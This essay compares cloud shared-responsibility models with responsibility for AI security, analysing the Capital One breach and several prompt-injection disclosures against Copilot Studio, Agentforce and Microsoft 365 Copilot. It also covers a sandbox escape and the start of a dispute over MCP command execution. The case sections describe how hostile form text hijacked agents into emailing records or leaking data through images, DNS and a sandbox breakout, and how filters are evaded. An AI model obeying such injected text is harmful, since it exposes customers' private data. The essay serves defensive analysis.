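# Why responsibility for AI security is harder to divide than responsibility for cloud security

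## How responsibility is divided in the cloud, and what makes the division work

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage or finished software from a provider over the internet instead of running them in one's own building. A company that does this hands part of its security work to the provider and keeps the rest. Providers set out the split in a shared responsibility model, a table of security tasks that shows who must do each one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft both publish such models.

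AI systems usually involve more parties than cloud services do. One company may train the model, another host it, a third build a product on it and a fourth offer that product to the public, and a single failure can pass through all of them. Whether a table of responsibilities like the cloud's could work for AI depends on why it worked in the cloud, where the arrangement was messier than its present reputation suggests.

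### What moves from customer to provider

An organisation that runs its own machines on its own premises secures everything, from the door locks to the data. Microsoft's training page *Describe the shared responsibility model* sets out three kinds of cloud service, with the provider taking over more of this work in each than in the one before.

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents bare virtual machines. The provider secures the datacentre, the network hardware and the physical hosts, while the customer secures the operating system, the applications, the network controls and the data. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also takes on the operating system and the environment programs run in, so the customer is responsible for its own code, settings, access rules and data. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application, such as web-based email. The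 provider runs all of it, and the customer decides who may log in, what data goes in and how to set the options.

The customer is always responsible for its data, user accounts and configuration choices, because a provider can see a setting but often cannot tell whether the customer intended it. *Shared Responsibilities For Cloud Computing*, a Microsoft white paper (Simorjay, 2016), gives the example of a web service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The service was open to public view by default, which might or might not have been what the customer wanted.

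Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the hardware, software, networks and buildings that run its services, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. A customer that rents a virtual machine from EC2, AWS's computing service, must patch the machine's operating system and manage any software it installs. With S3, AWS's storage service, AWS runs the operating system and platform, and the customer manages its data, its encryption options and the permissions to read its files.

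In these documents, a "shared" duty can consist of separate jobs, each with one owner. AWS lists patching as a shared control, but AWS patches the infrastructure and the customer patches its own systems. Simorjay's example of a shared duty also consists of two jobs. The customer configures multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and Microsoft makes sure that the feature works.

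### How many tasks are really shared

Microsoft publishes its current matrix with ten rows and four columns:

| Task | On-premises | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Configurations and settings | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Identities and users | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Client devices | Customer | Customer | Customer | Shared |
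| Applications | Customer | Customer | Shared | Shared |
| Network controls | Customer | Customer | Shared | Microsoft |
| Operating system | Customer | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Physical hosts | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Physical network | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Physical datacentre | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Of the 40 cells, 24 are the customer's responsibility, 12 are Microsoft's, and four are shared, across three rows. Even without the on-premises column, where the customer has nobody to share with, only four of the remaining 30 cells are shared.

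PointGuard AI, which sells AI security software, gives a different count in its blog post *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire*. It says the standard Microsoft model has 28 "control areas", six of them shared. But the post's illustration comes from Microsoft's *Driving data security is a shared responsibility*, which lists seven responsibilities. The illustration has seven rows and four columns, so PointGuard probably counted its 28 cells as areas. Six shared cells would fit Simorjay's white paper, which describes identity as shared in PaaS and SaaS, applications in PaaS, network and host controls in IaaS, and end-point devices in SaaS.

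The slip matters somewhat to the argument about AI, because PointGuard goes on to cite an AI responsibility model with nearly 100 control areas, 30 of them shared. Shared areas make up about 21% of the cloud model and 30% of the AI model, a smaller difference than the counts of six and 30 suggest. Both percentages depend on how finely the control areas are divided.

The cloud table has also had inconsistencies, and some of its assignments have changed. Simorjay assigns end-point protection solely to customers early in the white paper but describes it as shared under SaaS in the conclusion. Microsoft still has this discrepancy, since its main Azure page lists endpoints among the responsibilities a customer always retains, while its matrix shows client devices as shared under SaaS. In 2016 Microsoft listed network controls under IaaS and identity management under PaaS and SaaS as shared. The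 current matrix assigns all three to the customer alone, although the identity row now has a narrower name.

### The Capital One breach

In July 2019 Capital One, a large American bank, disclosed that an intruder had taken the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada. The bank kept the data on AWS. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) reconstructs the route from interviews with security experts, one of whom knew details of the investigation:

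1. Capital One ran ModSecurity, an open-source web application firewall (a filter for web traffic), on its AWS systems. A misconfiguration let an outsider trick the firewall into passing requests on to internal services. This kind of attack is called server-side request forgery, or SSRF.
2. The intruder used the trick to reach AWS's metadata service, which hands each rented machine temporary credentials for other AWS services.
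3. The metadata service returned the credentials that belonged to the firewall.
4. Capital One had given the firewall too many permissions. Its credentials were good for listing the bank's stored files and reading their contents, and the intruder copied them.

The firewall's settings and permissions were the bank's. The metadata service was AWS's, and it behaved as AWS had designed it.

Under AWS's published division of responsibility, the fault was the customer's. By March 2019 AWS was telling customers that they were responsible for any application software they installed on rented machines, which included ModSecurity. AWS held to this position after the breach. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden in August 2019 that the cause was a firewall error, made worse by permissions that were "likely broader than intended". His reason, according to Banking Dive, was that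 only customers know "what they intended with resources under their control."

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also held the bank responsible, and announced a penalty of $80 million on 6 August 2020 (OCC, 2020). In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC found that Capital One had failed to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud in or around 2015. It also found weak network controls, poor handling of alerts, an internal audit that missed numerous gaps, and a board that did not hold managers to account for some of the gaps the auditors did raise. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order contains no finding about AWS and does not mention the breach, though the Associated Press linked the penalty to the breach in Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). Capital One paid the penalty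 to the US Treasury, not to the people whose data the intruder took.

### A line in dispute

Many people thought AWS should have been held more responsible. Evan Johnson, who managed a security team at the internet company Cloudflare, pointed out that AWS could have required extra identifying information in every request to the metadata service, as Google already did on its own cloud, though he granted that this might break a lot of existing customer software. Wyden argued more broadly in his August letter, which Compliance Alliance quotes, that when several organisations make similar mistakes, "it is time to ask whether the underlying technology needs to be made safer".

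Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren then asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate Amazon. They argued in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a press release from Wyden's office, that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, they said that Google had added protection against the attack in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and that the attack had been publicly demonstrated in 2014. AWS called their letter baseless and said an intruder with that much access could have used other methods. That may be true of the intruder, but it doesn't explain why AWS had left open a route that two competitors had closed.

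AWS changed its product anyway. SecureWorld reported that AWS promised Wyden it would scan for customers' misconfigured firewalls, so the provider would now check something that customers were responsible for. In November 2019, AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* introduced a second version of the metadata service. This version requires software to open a session and show a token before it receives credentials, and a request relayed by a tricked firewall will normally lack a token. AWS conceded no fault and described the old version as "fully secure" in the launch text, which is preserved in *Defense in depth against SSRF vulnerabilities with the EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019), a post on the link blog inks.

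The new version was optional at first. Four years later, in November 2023, AWS made it the default for quick launches from its web console (AWS, 2023), and in March 2024 it let customers make it the default for a whole account (AWS, 2024). Even the account-wide setting doesn't affect existing machines, which AWS tells customers to change by hand.

Google Cloud had already introduced the term "shared fate" for this kind of help in 2021, according to PointGuard. The idea is that a provider should not only define the boundary but also help customers stay secure through better defaults and tools. The metadata change fits that description well, though AWS might call it something else. Comparing the confusion in AI with today's tidy cloud matrix therefore means comparing a young arrangement with one that people had argued over for more than a decade.

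### Three conditions

The matrices and the Capital One record suggest that three conditions made the division of responsibility in the cloud work as well as it did. These conditions are an inference, and no provider publishes them.

The first is a specified boundary: anyone who finds a fault must be able to find the row of the table that covers it. ModSecurity was software that a customer had installed on a rented machine, and AWS had published a sentence saying who was responsible for such software.

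Each side must also be able to inspect and repair its own part. Capital One could read its firewall's settings and cut its permissions, and AWS could redesign the metadata service, without asking the other. Where customers cannot inspect something themselves, such as the inside of a datacentre, auditors do it for them. Microsoft advises customers to ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 assessment, in which an auditor examines a provider's controls over a period of time, and to check in the contract how much of an audit report they may see. In practice, customers may lack the knowledge to inspect even their own part. Johnson thought that recognising the SSRF risk took specialised knowledge of AWS, and that the risk would not appear in any critical configuration guide.

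Finally, there must be records that show on which side a failure began. AWS and the senators disagreed about who was to blame, but they largely agreed that the attacker got through a misconfigured firewall and then used SSRF to reach the data.

These three conditions help to locate a fault, but they don't determine who should have prevented it. That is why people could disagree about who was to blame for the Capital One breach even though all three conditions held fairly well.

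### The parties to an AI system

Suppose that a furniture shop puts an AI assistant on its website. A customer writes that a table arrived broken. The assistant looks up the order, reads the returns policy and issues a refund. At least six parties may stand behind that exchange, or be in it:

| Party | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains a model and releases it or sells access to it | The company whose language model writes the replies |
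| Platform provider | Hosts models or applications and supplies computing, identity and access services | The cloud company on whose machines the assistant runs |
| Application developer | Builds a product on a model, adding instructions, data and tools | The software firm that built the assistant |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers | The shop |
| Tool maker | Writes functions that the model can call | The payments company behind the refund function |
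| Data supplier | Provides text or other data that the model reads | The manufacturer that wrote the product manual, or the customer who filled in the complaint form |

Each party may control one or more layers of the system: the model, the platform, the application, the data or how people use the system. The assistant is an agent because its model chooses and carries out actions over several steps. It acts through tools, which are functions outside the model, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. Developers can connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard first published by the model provider Anthropic. The shop may also turn on human approval, which makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts.

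Such a system can fail in ways that have no row in the cloud matrix. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in data that the model reads, such as a line in the complaint form telling the agent to refund every order on the account. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact, such as a 90-day right of return that the shop never offered. Model drift is a change over time in a deployed model's performance, caused by changes in its inputs, the model itself or the system that serves it.

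In a responsibility matrix, the responsible party does a task and the accountable party answers for the result. For example, the developer might test the refund function, while the shop answers to the customer for wrong refunds. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It gives a flaw a number and names the affected product, and so points to the product's maker.

One company can fill several roles. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, uses models from OpenAI. Microsoft is both the application developer and the platform provider, and OpenAI is a model provider that the customer may never deal with.

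Early attempts to divide responsibility for AI security involved only two parties. *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), a proposal on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, split the duties between an "AI service provider" and an "AI service user". Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust* divides tasks between Microsoft and the customer's organisation across three layers: platform, application and usage. The platform layer covers model safety and training data, the application layer covers plugins and application design, and the usage layer covers user training. For a finished product like Copilot, the division is fairly clear. Microsoft runs the model and application, and the customer controls access and trains its staff. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has since proposed a framework with five layers (CoSAI, 2026).

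The division is less clear for PaaS, the middle column. Microsoft's overview describes model tuning and integration as shared, then a few paragraphs later assigns fine-tuning and integration to the customer. Responsibility for prompt injection is even harder to assign. Microsoft makes customers accountable for mitigating it, but in describing the layers, it also says one safety system should filter harmful inputs at the platform and another should inspect content in the application.

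A clear line may still be possible. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* argues for one. It is an opinion piece from a security company whose researchers had reported flaws in several AI tools, and it says the vendors almost universally answered that anything outside the model itself was out of scope. It proposes applying the cloud categories to AI. A chatbot vendor would secure the whole platform and its interface. Vendors that accept plugins would confine them and enforce permissions, while customers would vet what they install. An organisation that builds its own agents would be responsible for their design and data flows, and the model provider for the model's integrity. On this view, responsibility is unclear because AI vendors haven't yet written a table dividing it, as cloud providers eventually did, and editing could fix the inconsistencies in Microsoft's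 documentation.

### Why the conditions may fail for AI

The doubt is whether better drafting would be enough, and it takes a different form for each condition.

Capital One's firewall acted on an outsider's text, as a language model can, and AWS could respond by requiring a token. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the customer's complaint and the returns policy all reach the model as text through one channel, and nothing in it reliably marks which parts the model should follow, so prompt injection has no complete fix. A hostile line in the complaint form arrives as data but acts as an instruction, so it belongs in both rows of a table that lists data and application design separately.

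A deployer that buys access to a model can't inspect its internals to find the cause of a bad answer, or fix the fault there. It can work around the fault by changing the instructions, removing a tool or adding a filter. Cloud customers can't inspect a datacentre themselves either, and audits have served them tolerably well. But a datacentre auditor checks for a list of known controls, and it is much less clear what should be on the list for a model's behaviour.

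Records are harder to use for assigning responsibility in AI because models behave probabilistically. Microsoft once explained the cloud division by comparing it to a car, whose manufacturer must provide working brakes and whose driver must use them. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* gives the manufacturer's part to the model provider. But working brakes respond in much the same way every time, whereas a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Logs still help an investigator see what went in and what came out, and Microsoft keeps Copilot's prompts and responses in the user's mailbox for this. But the investigator may not be able to tell whether the model's training, the developer's instructions or a retrieved document caused the answer, and running the exchange again may not reproduce it.

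These are reasons for suspicion, and we can judge how much they matter only by examining actual failures. We can compare those failures by asking who could have prevented the harm, who had the information to foresee it, who could repair the fault, and who bore the loss.

For Capital One, the answers differ from question to question. Either the bank or AWS could have blocked the attacker's route. If the senators were right about the 2014 demonstration, AWS was better placed to know about the weakness in its metadata service. The bank was better placed to know what its firewall had permission to read. The bank could repair its own systems, but only AWS could change the service for all customers. The bank paid the fine, and 106 million people lost control of their data.

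## Prompt injection: the Copilot Studio and Agentforce leaks

Real products have been open to the kind of attack shown in the furniture shop's complaint form. On 15 April 2026 Capsule Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed two flaws that let a stranger steal a company's customer records by filling in one of its public forms. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. PipeLeak affected Agentforce, the equivalent from Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers. Both are indirect prompt injections and work in nearly the same way, but the two vendors gave different answers about who was responsible.

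Capsule had a commercial interest in publicizing the leaks. It announced $7 million of funding on the same day, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). Most of the technical detail comes from Capsule's own tests, but Microsoft confirmed the Copilot Studio flaw and Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection.

### From a public form to an outgoing email

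A Copilot Studio agent can start work when somebody submits a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) and CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describe how Capsule exploited this:

1. The attacker writes a comment in the form, worded to look like a message from the system that runs the agent.
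2. Copilot Studio joins the comment directly onto the agent's own instructions and passes the whole text to the model.
3. The model follows the attacker's text instead of the original instructions. It looks up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in the SharePoint lists that the agent can read.
4. The agent emails the records to the attacker through Outlook.

The attacker needs no account. Two safeguards failed to stop the theft. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. The data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving a company, did not trigger because the agent was sending an ordinary email with a tool it had permission to use.

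In PipeLeak, an attacker enters text in a lead form, a web page where potential customers leave their details. The text sits in the customer database until an employee asks the agent to review the new lead. The agent then treats the text as part of its task, retrieves other leads from the database and emails them out. Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee saw no sign that it had sent any.

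Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reports that anyone used these flaws against a real company. If someone had, the people listed in the records would have lost their privacy, and the company that deployed the agent would have had to explain the leak to them.

Both agents had what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", which *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) defines as access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, named the same combination to VentureBeat, which added that most working agents have all three because the combination makes them useful. The furniture shop's assistant would also have all three if it could look up orders, read complaints and send emails.

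### Microsoft's answer and Salesforce's

Microsoft treated ShareLeak as a fault in its product. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, with nothing for customers to install. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that the flaw appeared in the public catalogue under that identifier a week after the patch, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

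Claw Times, an online news site, reported that the patch had not fully stopped the leak, but it seems to have misread VentureBeat's article. VentureBeat reported that data leaked despite the safety mechanisms during Capsule's testing. It didn't say that Capsule repeated the attack after the patch.

Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific" and pointed out that customers could turn on human approval. It had not issued a CVE or an advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published. Salesforce was in effect treating the outgoing email as a matter of configurations and settings, which Microsoft's cloud matrix assigns to the customer in every column. Capsule replied that the default was insecure because a system built for automation shouldn't let a stranger's text redefine the agent's goals.

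Salesforce then told VentureBeat that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human approval the default for emails that agents send, Claw Times reported. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, says that both companies issued patches, which is broader than what Salesforce claimed. Salesforce changed its default within days of the publicity, whereas AWS took four years after the Capital One breach to make its safer metadata service a default anywhere.

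Microsoft's customers still had to find out whether anyone had used the flaw before it was patched. VentureBeat advised them to check their records for signs of an attack from 24 November, when Capsule discovered the flaw, to 15 January, when Microsoft patched it. The flaw presumably existed before Capsule found it, so a careful customer would start earlier. The search would also be awkward, because the customer would be looking for one email among many that the agent sent with its own permissions. At Capital One, by contrast, investigators could trace a request through a misconfigured firewall.

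Both vendors had reason to expect attacks of this kind. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim published in June 2025, let an incoming email make the assistant leak private data. Microsoft had known of it since January, tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Ten months before PipeLeak became public, Aim's Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that his biggest concern was that the flaw might apply to other agents, and he named Agentforce. A Salesforce customer could have read the same article but, unlike Salesforce, would not have known how Agentforce assembled the text it sent to the model.

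### Closing one exit at a time

The security firm Noma had already disclosed a similar Agentforce leak, ForcedLeak, in September 2025. It also relied on hostile text in a lead form and an employee who later asked the agent about the lead. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) and SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* both trace the leak to an expired web domain. The agent's reply contained an image whose web address included the stolen data, so loading the image sent the data to whoever owned the domain. The expired domain was still on Salesforce's list of domains from which its pages could load images, and Noma bought it.

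Salesforce first corrected the list, as Willison explains, and then added a control called Trusted URLs to stop agents from sending output to unapproved web addresses. This closed the route through images and links. But text from the form still reached the model, and the agent could still send email, the route PipeLeak used.

In September 2026, a year after ForcedLeak, the security firm Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, a third leak through lead forms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes how the attack bypassed Trusted URLs through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. Looking up a domain name sends that name to the domain's owner, so an attacker can collect data hidden in the name even if no page loads.

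| Flaw | Product | Way in | Way out | Vendor's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Agentforce | Lead form | Image address on a lapsed domain | Corrected the domain list, added Trusted URLs |
| ShareLeak, April 2026 | Copilot Studio | SharePoint form | Outlook email | Internal patch, details unpublished |
| PipeLeak, April 2026 | Agentforce | Lead form | Email | Approval by default for agents' emails |
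| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Agentforce | Lead form | DNS lookups | Fixed the gap in Trusted URLs |

The repairs to Agentforce all blocked routes by which data could leave. Salesforce can block each route that someone reports, which customers could not have done themselves, but the next researcher only has to find one that hasn't been reported.

Microsoft has had the same experience with its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that former members of the EchoLeak team, now at Cato Networks, had found three more ways to get data out by December 2026. In one, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched an image address that contained the data. In another, Copilot created documents containing links, which Microsoft's own background systems opened. In the third, the data left through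 the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft patched all three.

### Why the way in stays open

Databases had a problem that looks very similar, and the industry largely solved it. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's name and adds whatever the visitor types to the command "find the customer called". The visitor can then type something that ends the name and begins a new command. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases.

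The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses the command before filling in the name. The database can then only look up whatever the visitor typed as a name.

A language model has no step at which anyone could separate instructions from data. In December 2025, David C, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Training can make the model give more weight to the developer's instructions, but it doesn't guarantee this in the way that a database always treats a parameter as data.

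David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls the model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that someone will confuse it and to limit the consequences.

stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists ShareLeak under an older way of thinking, as command injection, which means that software failed to neutralise "special elements" that could change a command. SQL has such elements, including the quotation mark that ends a name, but English doesn't, because almost any sentence can serve as an instruction. The classification therefore suggests a repair that isn't available.

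The history of SQL injection is still the best precedent for people who want a clear line of responsibility. David C recalls that these attacks peaked around 2010, after years when few websites were protected, and are now rare because defaults and practices improved. Once parameterised queries existed, people could reasonably blame a developer who didn't use them. No model provider has yet been able to supply an equivalent defence against prompt injection, so developers can't reasonably be blamed in the same way.

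### What each layer can do

Several parties can add partial defences, which can still be worth having. The model provider can train its model to follow the developer's instructions over text in the data that merely looks like an instruction. This benefits every customer, and customers can't do it themselves. Developers and platform providers can also mark which text is data. David C cites Microsoft research which found that this makes injection harder.

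Filters try to recognise an attack before the model acts on it, but they can miss attacks because the same request can be phrased in many ways. When Zenity reported an earlier leak in Copilot Studio, Microsoft issued a fix within two months. Zenity's tests, which the Cloud Security Alliance published, suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that now caught the reported attack, and Zenity warned that this didn't make customers' agents safe. Microsoft's injection filter also failed to stop the three Copilot leaks that Cato found. Attackers can also defeat a filter that reads one message at a time by spreading an instruction over several harmless-looking messages. In ShareLeak, the detection worked, but the warning didn't trigger a block.

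Limits on data and tools work whether or not the model is fooled. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who fills in a lead form has no right to read the customer database or send email from the company's account. Under this rule, an agent couldn't do either while reading that form, and PipeLeak would have been harmless.

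The rule makes agents much less useful. The person who proposed it conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents," according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. For example, an employee who asks an agent to compare a new lead with existing customers needs the combination that the rule forbids.

Deployers often give agents too many permissions. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering body IEEE, told VentureBeat that organisations clone employees' accounts for their agents, which then use far more permissions than the employees would. Capital One made a similar mistake when it gave its firewall permission to read the bank's stored files. The cloud's division of responsibility carries over well to this part of the problem, because the customer can both see and fix permissions.

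A more flexible approach is to build the limits into the application. David C names work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this. Their system, CaMeL (2025), divides the job between two models and an ordinary program:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes out the steps needed to fulfil it.
2. A separate model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts items from it, such as a name or a date.
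3. The program carries out the steps. It keeps track of where each item came from and checks a set of rules before each use of a tool.

If an employee asks such a system to summarise a lead, the steps don't include sending an email, and nothing in the form can add that step. The system guarantees that untrusted text can't change which steps it takes and that data can't go where the rules forbid. The text can still mislead in other ways, for example by making the summary false. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

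A drop of seven percentage points seems small in return for a guarantee, but the benchmark leaves out some of the drawbacks. Someone who knows the customer's business has to write the rules about which data may go where. Fixing the plan in advance also works poorly for an agent that must read a document before it can decide what to do next. The provider could secure the mechanism while the customer set the rules, much as they divide the work in the cloud.

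The last technical defence is to check what an agent sends out. Trusted URLs does this, and VentureBeat suggests also restricting an agent's emails to addresses inside the organisation. That restriction would have blocked ShareLeak's email regardless of how the model behaved, but it would also disable an agent whose job is to write to customers. Capsule sells a different check, in which small language models assess each tool call before it runs. Elia Zaitsev of CrowdStrike, a security company with its own product for monitoring agents, objected that such assessments are themselves unpredictable and "cannot always work."

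### What a 1% success rate means

Model training and filters lower the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose that they lower it to 1%, so that the agent resists 99 attempts out of 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it resists all of 100 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A tenfold improvement, to a success rate of 0.1%, lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to about 10%. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts raises it back to 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the provider would need to reduce the success rate to about one in 10,000. A public form costs nothing to fill in, and ShareLeak and PipeLeak each needed only one success to reach a whole set of records.

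Real attempts are not independent, so the true probability may be lower or higher than 63%. Suppose the 1% is an average over customers, where one agent in 100 has a weakness that always works and the other 99 never fail. An attacker who makes 100 attempts against a randomly chosen agent then still has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than 63%. David C advises developers to log failed uses of tools, since attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and the failures could expose the attackers early.

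A model provider can guarantee an attack success rate under stated test conditions, but not that an attack on a particular customer will fail, because that depends on how many attempts the customer's form allows and what the agent can do when one gets through. The customer controls both but can't measure the success rate without attacking its own agent many times. A rule enforced outside the model is easier to guarantee. For example, a platform provider can ensure that an agent cannot email anyone outside the company, and the customer can test this.

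### Whether approval is the customer's job

Salesforce's first answer to PipeLeak had some merit, because only the customer knows whether its agent should be writing to strangers. A sales agent may do so all day, while an agent that sorts leads may never need to. Microsoft leaves cloud settings to the customer for the same reason. Requiring approval before every message also has an advantage over a filter, because no wording in a form can make the software skip that step.

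On this view, approval resembles multi-factor authentication, where the provider makes the feature work and the customer turns it on. The customer's employee sees that an email to an unknown person contains hundreds of customer records, and refuses to approve it.

Paz thought this defeated the purpose. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," he told VentureBeat. A company buys an agent to save its staff work, and an employee who has to check every step saves little time. People who see a long run of harmless requests will probably also stop reading them carefully.

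Paz's objection is strongest against requiring approval for every action, but Salesforce's new default requires it only before an agent sends an email. The agent can still read a lead, look up records and draft a reply without approval. VentureBeat itself recommends approval for external messages as an interim measure, and Paz sells an alternative to it. The burden should be small for a company whose agents rarely write to outsiders.

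A more serious gap is that approval covers only the steps the product recognises as actions. In ForcedLeak the data left when a page loaded an image, and in SalesBleed it left through DNS lookups, so requiring approval for emails would have stopped neither. The victims of Cato's three attacks on Copilot had nothing to approve either. A customer can reasonably take responsibility for the decisions the product presents to it, but the vendor has to be responsible for leaks through routes the customer never sees, because only the vendor can find and close those routes.

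Before approval became the default, a customer that did nothing was exposed to this attack. Now a customer is exposed only if it turns approval off, in which case Salesforce has a much better argument that the customer chose the risk.

### What vendors count as a vulnerability

Customers normally use a CVE to find out which product to update, but Microsoft had already fixed ShareLeak. Its CVE mainly served to put on record that the fault lay in Microsoft's product. Capsule called it "highly unusual" for a vendor to assign a CVE to prompt injection in a platform for building agents, although Microsoft had already assigned one to EchoLeak, in its office assistant. VentureBeat wrote that customers' security chiefs "carry the risk alone" if vendors classify these flaws as configuration issues.

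Even when a vulnerability has an official record, the record can contain little detail. According to ShareLeak's official description, Copilot Studio exposed sensitive information to an unauthorised person over a network. The description doesn't mention a form, an email or prompt injection, so a customer could not learn from it which agents to check. When Infosecurity Magazine reported Cato's findings, two of the three CVEs were still reserved numbers without public details.

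Severity scores are also open to dispute. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published a chain of flaws that let an attacker steal emails and files through Copilot after a single click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Varonis called the chain critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click. A customer deciding how urgently to look for signs of theft has to choose between these ratings, and each company benefits from the one it gave.

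Bug bounties, which vendors pay to outsiders who report flaws, are another sign of what a vendor accepts as its own problem. Microsoft paid the security firm Rubrik $48,000 for reporting an attack that began with instructions hidden in a document, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* (2026), a Japanese news report. The instructions led Copilot to break out of its code sandbox and open a two-way channel to the attacker, who could then question the victim's Copilot about the victim's files. The victim saw only a harmless answer about the document.

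The CVE for that attack describes a path traversal flaw in the software that runs Azure's containers, which let a program reach files outside the area set aside for it. The bug and its repair were both conventional, and Microsoft finished the repair on its servers about two months after Rubrik's report. Rubrik's Ori Lahav also blamed an ordinary design flaw, in which the sandbox could not connect to the internet but the machine underneath it could. The hidden instructions that started the attack exploited the weakness that David C describes, and patching the container software did not remove that weakness.

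## Tool connections: the dispute over command execution in the Model Context Protocol

Microsoft could repair Copilot's sandbox on its own servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also has a conventional weakness, but the affected code runs inside many other organisations' products, and its maintainers don't consider the weakness a flaw.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (15 April 2026) reported that MCP's official development kits run any command an application passes to them, even if the command doesn't start an MCP server. Outsiders who can influence the command can therefore take over the machine. OX wanted the kits themselves fixed, but Anthropic, which created MCP, declined. OX sells tools that scan code for security problems and added a check for this one to its products.

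### How MCP starts a program

A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server, even if it is only a small script on a laptop, and the application that connects to it is the client.

A client reaches a distant server over the web. For a server on the same machine it normally uses STDIO, short for standard input and output, which is an ordinary way for running programs to pass text to each other. The client has to start the local server first:

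1. A configuration entry gives a command and its arguments, such as "run the file returns.py with Python".
2. The client hands the entry to the software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code that handles the protocol.
3. The SDK has the operating system run the command.
4. The SDK sends the new program an opening message and waits for the reply that an MCP server would give.
5. If no such reply comes, the SDK reports an error.

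The command has already run by the time the error appears. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives the example of a command that deletes every file on the machine. The SDK couldn't send its opening message any earlier, because a program can't reply until it is running. The SDK could, but doesn't, check the command against a list of permitted commands before running it.

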